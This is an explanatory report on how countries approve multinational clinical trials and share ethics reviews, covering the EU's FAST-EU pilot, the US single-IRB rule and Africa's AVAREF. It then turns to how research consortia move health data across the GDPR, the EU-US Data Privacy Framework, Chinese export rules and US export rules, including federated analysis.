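In early 2026, ahead of the new law, European regulators began FAST-EU, a voluntary pilot that tests shorter deadlines for trials in more than one country. It allows 70 days from application to decision, including the sponsor's time to answer questions. The pilot is expected to end in early 2027, according to HPRA's *FAST-EU* (2026), a notice from Ireland's drug regulator.

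In May, *FAST-EU* (2026), by AGES, the Austrian health and food safety agency that came up with the idea, reported that the pilot had accepted 15 trials and completed three. AGES wrote that all three finished within 70 days, but also that they had met the target or come close. A later count in the Austrian Medicines and Medical Devices Agency's *Facilitating and Accelerating Strategic Clinical Trials in the EU FAST-EU update* shows 83 expressions of interest, 19 trials selected and seven completed. The trials involved 8.4 countries on average and 22 at most.

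The pilot suggests that several countries can approve a trial together in about ten weeks. It's weaker evidence that they could do so for every trial, because the organisers accepted fewer than a quarter of the trials offered, and sponsors who volunteer for a fast review are likely to have their documents ready. Regulators can also give a few showcase trials more attention than they could give to hundreds. Seven completed reviews are too few to tell whether reviewers miss more problems when they work faster, and those problems might appear only after patients had taken the drug.

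### Why there is no single ethics committee

A multinational trial submitted through one application still needs an ethics review in each country. The Regulation leaves that review to a committee "in accordance with the law of the Member State concerned", so a trial in four countries needs at least four committees. Rafael Dal-Ré, a Spanish researcher on clinical trials and their ethics, calls the single ethics committee for multinational trials a misconception. The Biotech Act would let countries share some of the review work without creating a common committee.

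It makes sense to keep local committees for Part II, because a Belgian committee is poorly placed to judge whether a Polish consent form is clear or whether a poor patient in Seville would find a payment hard to refuse. The case for local committees is much weaker for Part I. A drug's toxicity is the same in every country, and four committees that read the same laboratory results may add delay without adding much knowledge. They can still disagree about how much risk is acceptable, but that is a disagreement about values, which a country may want its own committee to settle.

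In Africa, reviewers from several countries assess some trials together, but there, too, each country then decides for itself.

### The American single committee

The United States has gone further inside its own borders. Since January 2020, section 46.114 of the Common Rule has required American institutions that take part in the same federally funded study to rely on one ethics committee. The rule covers only "the portion of the research that is conducted in the United States". If 20 American hospitals and one Ugandan hospital join a trial, one committee can approve it for the 20, but the Ugandan hospital still needs approval under Ugandan law. Even within the United States, a Native American tribe can require its own review, and the funding agency can exempt a study if it decides that a single committee would be inappropriate.

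Before the rule, committees often disagreed about identical plans. *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (Green and colleagues, 2006) describes how 43 clinics for military veterans handled the same low-risk study of primary care. One site exempted the study from review, ten gave it a quick review, 31 required a full review and one rejected it as too dangerous. The process took about 4,680 hours of staff time, and two sites insisted on changes that increased the risk to participants.

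A central committee can be faster. *Costs and Benefits of the National Cancer Institute Central Institutional Review Board* (Wagner et al., 2010) compared cancer research sites that used a central committee with those that used their own. Sites using the central committee finished reviews about 34 days sooner and saved about six hours of staff work per study. The committee still cost about $55,000 a month more than it saved, partly because too few sites used it. The study did not compare the quality of the reviews because no standard definition of quality existed.

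There is still no measure of whether ethics committees protect participants. In 2023 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) recommended that federal agencies examine how to develop one. Without it, nobody can show that one committee protects people as well as 20 did, or that the 20 protected them well. The case for the American rule therefore rests on saved time and on the weakness of the old system. It would be stronger if the government had compared injuries and complaints before and after 2020.

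### Choosing a lenient reviewer

When one reviewer decides for everyone, a sponsor gains more from picking the reviewer most likely to approve. The GAO's 2009 test with a fictitious device company showed how easy this could be. Coast, a commercial committee in Colorado, was the only committee to approve the invented product, a gel for surgeons to pour into a patient's abdomen after an operation. The FDA later sent Coast a warning letter, and Coast closed that year.

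The same investigators also registered a fake ethics committee with the US health department and advertised its services. A real research company asked it to approve a site for a trial involving surgery, though nobody on the committee had any medical expertise. The test can't show how often sponsors look for lenient committees, but it shows that the government was not checking who the reviewers were.

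Commercial committees have a financial reason to please sponsors, because sponsors pay their fees and can take the next study elsewhere. They have also become more important. According to the GAO's 2023 report, independent committees, which don't belong to a university or hospital, handled about half of the reviews of new drug research in 2021, up from a quarter in 2012. The single-committee rule offers some protection for federally funded studies, since the funding agency must name or accept the committee, but no such agency is involved when a company pays for its own trial.

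European drug regulators compete for trials even though they are public bodies. European Biotechnology's *Fast-track trial approval* reports that Belgium aims to assess multinational trials in 35 days when it is the lead country, and that Spain and Germany are introducing their own fast routes. A sponsor might choose Belgium just because it is quick. A fast review isn't necessarily lenient, but a country that advertises its speed will find it awkward to ask for more time.

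The effect of a lenient lead country depends on whether the other countries can object. Suppose four of five countries each approve 5% of dangerous trials, the fifth approves 30%, and their errors are independent. These rates are invented. The table shows the chance that a dangerous trial goes ahead in one of the four strict countries.

| Who picks the lead | The strict country can refuse over safety | It cannot |
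|---|---|---|
| The sponsor, which picks the lenient country | 1.5% | 30% |
| A lottery among all five countries | 1.45% | 10% |

The sponsor gains almost nothing by choosing a lenient lead if the strict country can refuse, because the trial still has to pass a second review (30% × 5% = 1.5%). If the strict country can't refuse, choosing a lenient lead triples the danger compared with picking the lead by lottery. Real figures in the first column would be higher, because a country is less likely to study an application closely when another has already written the report.

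The Biotech Act would move Europe part of the way from the first column to the second, because ethics committees would keep their veto. It would also give sponsors more say over who leads. Each change is defensible by itself, but together they would make a lenient lead more valuable to sponsors and easier to get. If the EU wants to drop the safety objection, it should also stop letting sponsors choose the lead.

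A lottery would be the simplest replacement for the sponsor's choice. Under the proposal, the portal already designates a lead automatically if the country the sponsor chose declines and either several others volunteer or none does. It could do this for every trial. A pure lottery might send a gene therapy trial to a country with no experts in the field, so it should include only countries that have shown they can handle that type of drug. The lead could also depend on a fact about the sponsor, such as the location of its main establishment, which EU data protection law uses, but a company could choose its headquarters to get the lead it wants.

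The EU makes sponsors disclose earlier refusals, but this helps only against sponsors that try again after being refused. A sponsor that picks a lenient reviewer the first time has no refusal to disclose. To find those cases, regulators would have to give a second country a random sample of each lead's approved applications, without telling it the result, and compare the decisions. A lead that regularly approved trials the second country would have refused could then lose the right to lead.

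## When do countries accept each other's ethics reviews?

Countries rarely accept a foreign ethics review in place of their own. *Streamlining ethics review for international health research* (Rothstein, Zawati and colleagues, 2022) reports a survey of research law in 31 countries. Experts from only five (Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and Spain) said that approval in the researcher's country was enough. The survey asked about low-risk studies in which researchers recruit people online and collect their DNA by post, and even these five countries may make exceptions for clinical trials. Most of the experts could only predict how their country's laws would apply, because no authority had ruled on the question.

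### Reciprocity, delegation and federation

For *Expert perspectives on ethics review of international data-intensive research*, Dove and Garattini (2017) asked 25 experts how to avoid repeated reviews of the same project. The paper describes three models and calls all of them forms of mutual recognition. Only one of them, reciprocity, is mutual recognition in the narrower sense of accepting a completed review.

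| Model | How it works | Closest equivalent | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | Each side accepts the other's completed reviews | Mutual recognition | One agreement can cover a whole class of projects | The sides must first agree whose protections are good enough |
| Delegation | Institutions or governments hand the review to an existing committee before it starts | Lead-site approval | One committee can build up expertise and give one consistent answer | The others must accept the whole result, and someone has to choose the committee |
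| Federation | Several countries or institutions set up a central committee with members from each | Joint review, but with a single decision | Less duplication and lower cost | The members must agree on standards and share power |

Genetics projects had tried parts of these models by 2016. H3Africa, a programme of genetic research in Africa, held meetings with ethics committees to help them trust each other's reviews. The International Cancer Genome Consortium relied on agreements between health ministries to delegate reviews. Federation had the weakest record across borders. Indiana University and Moi University in Kenya had only proposed a shared committee, and a federated committee for research on children covered only Canada.

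In the EU's system for drug trials, the reporting Member State leads the scientific review and each country checks local matters itself, so the system doesn't fit any one model.

### A safe harbor for genetic research

Dove, Knoppers and Zawati (2013), in *An ethics safe harbor for international genomics research?*, proposed a new international body to carry out ethics reviews. A safe harbor spares organisations the usual regulatory burdens if they meet set conditions. This one would cover genetic research that moves data between more than two countries and involves no physical intervention, so it would exclude drug trials. It would work as follows:

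1. The researchers send one online application to the new body, the International Federation for Ethics Review. They must disclose any earlier applications to other committees and the results.
2. The federation forwards the application to a national coordinating office in each country where the project would run. The office checks it against that country's mandatory legal and ethical standards and can keep the project out of the country.
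3. Two of the federation's officers review the application separately. If both find only minimal risk and no national office has raised a serious ethical concern, the federation approves it.
4. Otherwise the federation's ethics committee decides, after giving the lead researcher a chance to present the project.
5. The researchers can appeal twice, the second time to an outside board.

A project would therefore need approval from both the federation and the country concerned. A lenient national office could approve a project only for its own country. Dove and colleagues still worried about "forum shopping", in which researchers design projects around the most lenient offices, so they wanted the federation to audit the offices' decisions.

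The central review would be harder to check. If the federation's officers underestimated the chance that someone could identify patients from their DNA, a national office looking only for breaches of its own law might not notice. The same mistake could then affect every country in the project.

The plan also required governments to sign up and pay dues. Ten years later, Rahimzadeh, Ambe and de Vries (2023), in *Enhancing Reciprocity, Equity and Quality of Ethics Review for Multisite Research*, knew of only one working international system of ethics review based on mutual recognition, the African Vaccine Regulatory Forum (AVAREF), which works quite differently from the plan.

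### Published lists of trusted countries

A country could also start recognising foreign reviews on its own, without a treaty or a new international body. *Legal and Ethical Challenges of International Direct-to-Participant Genomic Research* (Rothstein, Zawati and colleagues, 2019) applies this idea to rare diseases, where a study may need only one or two patients from each country. Online recruitment suits such research. A North American project on angiosarcoma, a rare cancer, registered 338 patients within 18 months, whereas the largest earlier study covered 222 patients treated over 14 years. Extending such a project to 30 more countries could require 30 ethics applications for a few dozen patients.

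Under the proposal, the participants' country acts first. Suppose Peru wants to make it easier for its patients to join Canadian studies. Its research authority would ask whether Canada's written rules match Peru's ("equivalence") and whether Canadian committees protect people in practice ("adequacy"). A country with excellent rules that nobody enforced would pass only the first test.

If Canada passed both, Peru would add Canada to a public list. A Canadian committee could then approve a study for Peruvian patients as well, after checking the list and considering whether the researchers had taken account of Peruvian culture. Peru could attach conditions, such as insurance for participants or a Peruvian research partner, and could still require its own approval for clinical trials. Canada wouldn't have to recognise Peru's reviews in return.

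Rothstein and colleagues argue that Peru would lose little by giving up its own review, because the research is low-risk, patients can find studies online and volunteer, and Peru is unlikely to sue a foreign researcher who has no continuing operations there. This is a good argument for studies that collect saliva samples, but it is weak for drug trials, which put patients at greater risk and usually need local hospitals. A host country can stop a drug trial, so it would lose real control by giving up its review.

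The proposal leaves open how a country should measure adequacy. Rothstein and colleagues also concede in their 2022 article that rich countries would benefit most at first, because they do most of the international research. Poorer countries could lose research partnerships and the chance to build up their own committees. A foreign team that no longer needs a local committee's approval has less reason to look for a local partner.

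### An unused American power

Since 1991, section 46.101(h) of the US Common Rule has let the head of a federal agency accept foreign procedures that give "at least equivalent" protection in place of the American ones. The provision applies to federally supported research abroad. As of 2019, according to Rothstein and colleagues, nobody had used the provision, and the federal Office for Human Research Protections had never found any country's protections equivalent.

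A Ugandan hospital in an American-funded trial therefore had to follow both the Common Rule and Ugandan law. An agency could change this without judging Uganda's whole system. Because the provision refers to procedures "prescribed by the institution", the agency could accept those of one well-run hospital.

Agencies may have held back because an official who accepts foreign procedures may be blamed if a participant is harmed, but will get little credit for the paperwork saved. Accepting them would also help only with research abroad. A Ugandan committee, for example, still could not approve a study for patients in the United States.

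### How AVAREF reviews a trial

The African Vaccine Regulatory Forum (AVAREF) brings drug regulators and ethics committees from several African countries together to examine a trial before each country decides. The World Health Organization (WHO) founded it in 2006 because a 2005 survey found that African countries' reviews of vaccine trials were weak, according to *The Role of The African Vaccine Regulatory Forum (AVAREF)*.

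A sponsor can ask for a joint review if its product has high public health value for African countries. AVAREF's *Scientific and regulatory support* explains that the secretariat chooses reviewers from across the continent based on the disease, the stage of development and the countries taking part. The reviewers use common forms and templates developed by experts from seven countries and described in *Harmonizing regulatory processes for clinical trials*. Representatives of the countries then meet with outside specialists and a neutral proctor, and the joint committee issues a decision for the national authorities to recognise. Local ethics committees can accept the review or opt out of the trial.

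AVAREF aims to finish a standard review in 60 days and an accelerated one in 30, or 15 in an emergency, according to *A roadmap for fostering timely regulatory and ethics approvals* (Cavaleri, Alves de Sousa and colleagues, 2025).

In an early AVAREF case, officials from Ghana, Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda met for two days in Arusha, Tanzania, in February 2015 to examine plans for Ebola vaccine trials. The sponsor answered their questions, and the hospitals and research centres showed that they were ready. The regulators made recommendations and promised to decide by a set time. Each country then carried out its own ethics and regulatory reviews, according to *Implementation of accelerated research*. AVAREF is thus closer to joint review than to mutual recognition, the term Rahimzadeh and colleagues use.

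AVAREF's first joint review of a multinational COVID-19 vaccine trial involved 14 countries, and 12 of them reached a decision in less than 25 days. AVAREF had committed to finishing joint ethics reviews within 10 working days. That target didn't include the time for national decisions, but AVAREF acknowledged that it had missed its deadlines. It blamed slow decisions by ethics committees and some regulators. Some countries also sent the sponsor further questions outside the joint process, sometimes ignoring adequate answers it had already given.

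Even so, 25 days is less than a quarter of the 106 that the EU allows for an ordinary trial, though regulators everywhere were speeding up their reviews of COVID-19 vaccines. Some of the extra questions may also have been useful, because a country that asks again later may catch a problem that reviewers missed at the joint meeting. Judging the delay would require knowing how many of the questions exposed a real fault.

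An international project to test COVID-19 treatments in hospital patients had much more trouble. It was planned for 21 countries, but only 11 approved at least one of its five trials, and only eight began recruiting. Cavaleri and colleagues blame the lack of coordinated review. The project isn't directly comparable with AVAREF, because it kept adding and dropping drugs, and some countries couldn't approve the changes fast enough.

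In *Joint reviews and scientific advice*, users of AVAREF's joint reviews report faster decisions and better cooperation, but also delays and countries that did not keep to the timetable. The article also draws on ANTICOV, which it calls Africa's largest COVID-19 trial of its kind. The article calls for common systems for submitting applications and paying fees.

### The African Medicines Agency

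AVAREF has since begun to review trials before they are needed. Between March and August 2025, 19 countries jointly examined master protocols for trials against filoviruses, the family that includes Ebola, according to AVAREF. A master protocol is a common plan under which researchers can test several products. Countries that have already studied the plan have less to check when an outbreak starts.

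It now works alongside the African Medicines Agency, an African Union body that began operating in October 2025. On 26 October 2026 the agency launched seven expert committees, one of which oversees clinical trials. allAfrica's *L'Agence africaine du médicament franchit une nouvelle étape* (2026) reports that its director general, Delese Mimi Darko, said the agency was not meant to replace national authorities or take away their sovereign responsibilities. A trial in five African countries will therefore still need five national decisions.

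By late October, 34 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified the African Medicines Agency's treaty (allAfrica's *African Countries Must Act On the Call to Ratify the Ama Treaty* (2026)). National regulators also differ in strength. Ten had reached the third level on WHO's scale of regulatory maturity (allAfrica's *African Medicines Agency Names Expert Committees to Strengthen Drug Regulation* (2026)), the level Cavaleri and colleagues would ideally want every country to reach in overseeing trials.

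The same news report includes some evidence that cooperation saves time. The median time for a joint assessment of a medicine in the East African Community, a regional bloc, fell from 553 days in 2015 to 259 in 2023. But those assessments are about whether a medicine is fit for sale, so the drop doesn't show whether ethics committees would approve trials faster.

The African Medicines Agency's first joint scientific work with European regulators was on an Ebola outbreak in June 2026 and included support for clinical trials, according to EMA's *African Medicines Agency (African Union)*.

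### Why committees distrust foreign reviews

Many members of ethics committees don't want to rely on a foreign review. Between November 2020 and January 2021, Rahimzadeh spoke with 12 members and colleagues of the COVID-19 Clinical Research Coalition, a network that promotes research for poorer countries. The 12 sat on committees in Africa, the Americas, the Caribbean, Europe and Central Asia.

They feared that recognition would leave local people without a say in research on their community. Some also thought it would conflict with their country's law. In Brazil, for example, the rules on ethics committees are tied to those on health care, so recognition would mean changing the rules for health professionals as well as researchers. Members in Ghana and Nigeria described similar obstacles.

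The most fundamental objection to accepting another country's review was a lack of trust between rich and poor countries. People in poorer countries had taken part in COVID-19 vaccine trials without getting a fair share of the vaccines. A country in that position has few safeguards against exploitation besides its own ethics review, so it has little reason to hand that review to a committee in the sponsor's country.

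African experts interviewed by Dove and Garattini worried about a double standard in which only one side's ethics committees would earn recognition. Their concern has some basis, since the United States had not found any foreign system equivalent in 28 years.

Twelve informal conversations during a pandemic cannot show how common these views are. However, the experts interviewed before COVID-19 had raised similar concerns. They considered local context and sensitivities the most significant challenge, and the difficulty of building trust between committees recurred across the challenges they described.

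Rahimzadeh and colleagues reply that countries can recognise each other's procedures without adopting each other's values. Suppose a British committee reviews a trial with sites in Kenya. The Kenyan committee could accept that the British committee had properly checked the trial's design and the completeness of the consent form. It could then spend its meeting on local matters, such as payments to participants, and could still reject the trial.

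This reply addresses the fear of losing control, but the more of the first review the Kenyan committee can reopen, the less time recognition saves, as AVAREF found when countries repeated questions. It also doesn't solve the legal problem in Brazil, which only a change in the rules can fix.

Good procedures don't guarantee similar decisions. Dove and colleagues cite a British study from 2006 in which three committees considered the same 18 applications. The committees agreed only slightly more than would be expected by chance, even though they worked in the same country.

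That finding also weakens the case for local review, because such disagreements can hardly all reflect local values. A Ghanaian expert told Dove and Garattini that a committee in the capital, Accra, might not understand customs elsewhere in Ghana. She expected local committees to do better but said nobody had tested this. Some other experts suspected that committees talk about local values mainly to keep their power. Professionals also dominate most committees, so a committee may know little about the poorest patients in its own city.

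Researchers can bring in local knowledge in other ways, such as by consulting patient groups or doctors in the country concerned. This may be enough for a study that needs only a saliva sample, but consultants chosen by the researchers are a poor substitute for a committee that can reject a risky trial.

### Disagreement inside Europe

Some European countries don't let one ethics committee approve a study for all their hospitals. *Bioethics committee approvals in multicentre laryngology research across Europe* (Wierzbicka, Zabrodsky and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 countries for the European Laryngological Society, whose members study the voice and throat. All 12 require ethics approval before research on people and ask for much the same core documents, including a study plan and a written consent form. They differ on how widely one approval applies, as these five examples show.

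| Country | Does one approval cover every hospital in the study? |
|---|---|
| France | Yes, through a national platform |
| United Kingdom | Yes, through a national application system |
| Germany | Not fully: after one main application, the other centres must validate it |
| Belgium | No, each institution asks its own committee to validate the study |
| Netherlands | Not always, and each institution must also declare that it is suitable |

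The differences matter most for research other than drug trials, because under EU law each country already makes a single decision on those. The comparison relies on an expert panel's knowledge, and a lawyer checked the legal summary. It describes rules and usual practice but can't show how individual committees behave.

A Belgian hospital that wants its own committee to check a study already approved by another Belgian committee is unlikely to accept a Polish approval unchecked. Cavaleri and colleagues therefore recommend that each country first choose a single committee for any multinational trial. That would be a big change in India, which has more than 4,000 committees. Uganda made a similar reform in 2014, and one committee there can now give an opinion for the whole country.

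Wierzbicka and colleagues suggest testing a compromise in which one committee reviews the ethical principles and each hospital checks only whether it can run the study safely and lawfully. The hospitals' checks should not become a second ethics review.

### The weakest recognised reviewer

Recognition has progressed most in two situations. A few countries seem willing to accept a foreign committee's approval when the research carries little risk. AVAREF's members accept a shared review of riskier trials, but they take part in it, use the same forms and can still refuse. They also choose products their countries badly need, which gives every member a reason to finish the review. Neither situation involves a country leaving the approval of a risky trial on its people entirely to a foreign committee.

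If a country accepted ethics reviews from every country on a published list, it would be only as safe as the most lenient country on that list. The proposal for such lists is meant to limit this risk by leaving the review to the researcher's own country. But a team with members in Canada, Spain and Brazil has three home countries, and it could apply through whichever is easiest.

Recognition could also extend to countries that nobody intended to include. Suppose Peru recognises Canada's reviews, and Canada recognises those of a third country that Peru has never examined. If Canada's acceptance counts as a Canadian approval, the third country's committees can approve projects for Peru. To prevent this, Peru should recognise a Canadian approval only when a Canadian committee did the review.

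Peru would also need to know whether the committees on its list review research well. Cavaleri and colleagues want WHO to assess ethics committees as it already assesses drug regulators. The experts whom Dove and Garattini interviewed disagreed about how much such schemes help. One said that accreditation, introduced in 2009, had greatly improved Uganda's committees. Others feared that it would encourage box-ticking, and one noted that Quebec's system, in place since 1994, had not sped up reviews until the province added practical support.

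An inspection of procedures can miss a committee that fills in every form and approves almost everything. As a better check, Rothstein and colleagues suggest having committees in different countries review the same applications for a time before any country relies on another's reviews. Some of these applications should be deliberately flawed, like the fake trial that American investigators sent to three committees.

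Suppose a careful committee approves 5% of seriously flawed applications and a lenient one approves 30% (both rates are invented). If each is tested with 20 such applications and fails by approving four or more, the lenient committee will fail about 89% of the time and the careful one less than 2%. With only one flawed application, the lenient committee would reject it 70% of the time, and its leniency would go undetected.

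## How do research consortia pool data under conflicting data laws?

Research consortia agree on common consent and access rules, leave control with the region the data came from, or run the analysis where the data is stored. All three make cooperation easier, but none exempts a consortium from the data laws of the countries involved.

Data is harder to share than an ethics review because a country's law can still apply after the data leaves. Once a Kenyan committee has accepted a British review, the ethics review is settled. But a Finnish hospital that sends patient records to Maryland must make sure they keep their European protection, and so must anyone who forwards them to a third country. American law also applies once the records arrive.

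The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person. Researchers usually replace names with codes and keep the key secure, but coded records are generally still personal data for whoever holds the key. American health privacy law is narrower. It lists 18 identifiers, such as names and phone numbers, and often treats coded records as de-identified if the risk of tracing someone is very small (Hou, Bisson and colleagues, *BRIDGE pilot study*, 2026). The GDPR can therefore apply to a file that American privacy rules don't cover.

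### Routes out of the EU

A hospital that wants to send personal data outside the European Economic Area needs one of the routes in the GDPR.

| Route | How it works | Difficulty for researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy decision | The European Commission finds that a country protects data about as well as the EU does | Few countries have one |
| Standard contractual clauses | The recipient signs a contract written by the Commission | Nobody may change the wording |
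| Agreement between public bodies, or a tailor-made contract | The parties write their own terms | Most versions need a regulator's approval |
| Code of conduct or certification | The recipient makes binding promises under an approved scheme | Schemes are slow to set up |
| Exceptions | The patient explicitly consents to the transfer, or an important public interest requires it | Regulators interpret them narrowly |

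The exceptions rarely suit a long project. ALLEA, EASAC and FEAM's *International Sharing of Personal Health Data for Research* (2021), a report by three networks of European academies, points out that patients who joined older studies probably did not consent to transfers without the usual safeguards. During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could use the public interest to justify a first transfer but not repeated ones.

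In 2020 the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Schrems II* that an exporter using the clauses must also check whether the destination country's law and practice protect people's fundamental rights. *Reconciling the biomedical data commons and the GDPR* describes this as a heavy burden on health bodies. A cancer registry, for example, may have to assess another country's surveillance law, and few registries have the staff to do this.

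### The clauses that NIH could not sign

NIH, the world's largest public funder of medical research, could not sign the standard clauses because they conflicted with American federal law. The main difficulties were that the clauses gave patients the right to go to court and imposed a duty to pay compensation. American agencies generally can't promise open-ended payments that Congress hasn't funded, and they have immunity from many lawsuits. Private companies could sign, so an American drug company could receive European records that a government cancer institute could not.

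The rules seriously disrupted some projects. Finland's public health institute stopped sending data to NIH for a long-running diabetes study. European contributions to a consortium of more than 60 cancer studies, run by the US National Cancer Institute, largely stopped. Letting American scientists log in to a European database didn't help, because the rules also cover remote access.

It is less clear how many projects were disrupted. The academies' summary says the problem affected more than 5,000 joint projects in 2019. But the body of their report puts the total number of ongoing collaborations between NIH and European countries at about 5,000, and adds that nobody knew how many of them shared data. The academies thought the proportion was probably high, but the figure is still a count of projects at risk, not of projects that stopped.

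The rules have changed only a little since. The Commission issued new clauses in June 2021, but the academies had already complained that the draft clauses left out redress and compensation. In April 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, adopted its draft *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes* (2026). They create no new transfer rules, according to Baker Botts' *EDPB issues draft guidelines for use of personal data for scientific research*. At the same meeting the board approved a certification scheme for transfers, the first European data protection seal of this kind (EDPB, 2026). But a certified recipient must also make enforceable promises, so a federal agency could face the same legal obstacle.

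### Whether the Data Privacy Framework still stands

The EU-US Data Privacy Framework, an adequacy decision that the European Commission adopted in July 2023, lets European organisations send personal data to American companies that publicly promise to follow its rules. It was still in force in early December 2026, though the Court of Justice had struck down both of its predecessors.

Philippe Latombe, a member of the French parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the Framework. The court refused on 3 September 2025, finding that American law protects personal data to a standard essentially equivalent to the EU's (eucrim's *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection*). Latombe has appealed to the Court of Justice, which has not yet ruled. His four grounds, set out in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), include the independence of the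 American court that hears Europeans' complaints and the lack of prior approval when intelligence agencies collect data in bulk.

The Framework faced a second threat when the US Supreme Court upheld President Trump's dismissal of a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the agency that enforces companies' promises under the Framework. The Framework explicitly refers to the FTC's independence. The privacy group noyb, which Schrems founded, ran the headline *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, and in July 2026 the EDPB asked the European Commission for a review.

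An adequacy decision remains valid until the Commission withdraws it or the Court of Justice annuls it, so the headline overstates the law. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) quotes a Commission official as saying in November that the ruling mainly concerned the commercial side of the Framework and that the Commission would continue to defend it. More than 3,700 organisations were taking part. But Schrems has already had two such agreements struck down and was preparing a third challenge, so a consortium that relies on the Framework would be wise to have standard clauses ready.

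The Framework doesn't solve NIH's problem, because only organisations subject to enforcement by the FTC or the US Department of Transportation may join. That excludes federal agencies and most universities. They still benefit indirectly, because the limits on American surveillance that accompany the Framework also protect data transferred by other legal routes. Those limits make the assessment required by *Schrems II* easier, but they don't let a federal agency sign a contract that US law forbids.

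### Chinese and American limits on exports

China regulates both genetic samples and genetic data. Under regulations in force since 2019, foreign organisations may not collect Chinese people's genetic material in China themselves. They need a Chinese partner that takes part throughout the research and has full access to the records. Sending samples abroad requires a permit. Before sharing genetic data with a foreign organisation, the Chinese partner must notify the authorities and give them a copy of the data. Since July 2023, sharing the exomes (the protein-coding parts of the genome) or whole genomes of more than 500 people has also required a security review.

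A US Justice Department rule in force since April 2025 restricts deals that give "countries of concern" (China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela) access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk. It covers genomes from more than 100 people and health records from more than 10,000, even if the data is anonymised or encrypted. Anonymising a dataset therefore doesn't exempt it from this rule, as it would from the GDPR.

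The American rule has large exceptions for research. It doesn't cover federally funded work, and it is aimed at commercial deals, so two scientists can share genome data for a joint paper if neither pays the other. But the rule forbids the exchange if a Chinese university gives the American scientist a grant on condition of receiving the data.

NIH closed some of this gap for its own databases. Since 4 April 2025, institutions in the same six countries may not use its controlled-access data, however few records they want and whoever funds the research. The restriction depends on where the institution is, so a Chinese scientist at a British university can still apply.

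Some cancer treatments involve removing a patient's immune cells, altering their genes in a laboratory and returning them to the patient. The Justice Department's rule exempted many FDA-regulated trials, and the FDA complained that companies had used this exemption to send Americans' cells to Chinese laboratories. In June 2025 the FDA announced that it would halt new trials that did this, and it began a review. The halt protects genetic information by restricting where the cells can be sent, but it could delay a trial if no American laboratory is ready to take over the work.

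These American limits and the GDPR restrict transfers on different grounds, so they can't be ranked by strictness. The GDPR may allow transfers to China if the safeguards protect patients well enough there. The American rules depend on which country receives the data, and because they are mainly about national security, a patient's consent doesn't lift them.

### Shared consent and access policies

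Much data goes unshared because consent forms differ. The Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, a network of research and health organisations, set out to fix this. Knoppers (2014), in *International ethics harmonization and the global alliance for genomics and health*, reported that more than 130 organisations working in 40 countries had signed a letter of intent. She expected agreement on technical standards to be easier than on ethics, and proposed making procedures compatible rather than identical.

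Research consortia can label data with standard codes for what participants have agreed to. If a patient has consented only to diabetes research by non-profit bodies, for example, the hospital attaches the codes for "disease-specific" and "not-for-profit use" to the patient's data. Searches by a drug company, or by a university studying cancer, then exclude the data without anyone having to read the consent form. But the codes only describe what the patient permitted, so the consortium still needs a lawful way to transfer the data out of the EU.

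The International Cancer Genome Consortium gave its members a common access policy. Anyone could download data that was unlikely to identify a patient. To get the rest, scientists applied to one office, which checked their project and made their institution promise not to try to identify anyone.

The consortium's largest joint study, the Pan-Cancer Analysis of Whole Genomes, compared tumours from more than 2,600 patients. It had planned to let scientists everywhere work on the data in one shared cloud, but the academies report that EU restrictions on transfers prevented it from setting up a truly international service. Because of American law, scientists also had to apply to NIH for the American patients' records and to the consortium's office for the others. Since April 2025, laboratories in China, a member of the consortium, have been unable to get the American records.

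### African control over African data

H3Africa, an African genetics programme, wanted to stop foreign laboratories from taking samples and publishing first. NIH and Wellcome, a British charity, paid for most of the programme. It stored samples in Nigeria, South Africa and Uganda, and gave its own scientists a head start of nearly two years before outsiders could publish from their data. An access committee then decided on requests for access, considering whether the work would benefit Africa.

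The genetic data went to an archive with sites in Britain and Spain. H3Africa could accept this because the archive only stored the files, while the programme's committee decided who could open them. This separated control over access from the place of storage, much as a data embassy does.

This control depends on contracts, and enforcing a contract abroad is expensive. In 2019 Stellenbosch University in South Africa demanded that the Wellcome Sanger Institute in Britain return DNA samples, after whistleblowers alleged that the institute planned to sell a research tool developed with African samples without proper agreements. The institute denied wrongdoing. A university that keeps its samples doesn't have to recover them from abroad, but it needs laboratories and computers good enough to do the work itself.

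### How a federated analysis works

In a federated analysis, the records stay where they are and only results travel. A typical study has these steps:

1. The partners agree on a question and obtain approval in each country.
2. Each hospital converts its records to a common format, so that "high blood pressure" means the same thing everywhere.
3. A coordinator sends the same program to every hospital.
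4. Each hospital runs the program on its own computers and checks that the results don't reveal anything about individual patients.
5. The hospitals send back their results, and the coordinator combines them.
6. For a complex model, the coordinator sends the combined version out again, and the hospitals repeat the last three steps until the model stops improving.

For simple statistics, combining summary figures from each hospital gives the same result as pooling the patient records. If a German hospital has 2,000 patients with an average blood pressure of 130 and an American one has 3,000 with an average of 140, the joint average is (2,000 × 130 + 3,000 × 140) / 5,000 = 136.

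The same is true of linear regression, which estimates how factors such as age and weight affect an outcome. Let Xᵢ be hospital i's table of patient characteristics and yᵢ its list of outcomes. Each hospital sends only the totals XᵢᵀXᵢ and Xᵢᵀyᵢ, and the coordinator calculates the effects β:

β = (Σ XᵢᵀXᵢ)⁻¹ (Σ Xᵢᵀyᵢ)

This is the formula for the pooled data, because the totals simply add up.

Neural networks lose a little accuracy in federated training, because hospitals have different patients and their copies of the model diverge between rounds of averaging. In a 2020 experiment on outlining brain tumours in scans, Micah Sheller and colleagues found that federated training across ten institutions reached 99% of the quality of training on pooled data. The scans came from a public collection that experts had already put into one format, so the experiment left out that step, which is most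 of the work.

Hou and colleagues found no practical guide to exchanging health data between the EU and the United States, so they wrote one with 30 steps, from early data protection assessments to checks on the final analysis. Of the 56 experts they surveyed, 68% wanted to reorder at least one of the ten preparatory steps. The guide is based on expert opinion, and the study did not test it on a real exchange. Many of its steps would also apply to a federated study, since the partners still need approvals, a common data format and secure connections.

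### What the results can reveal

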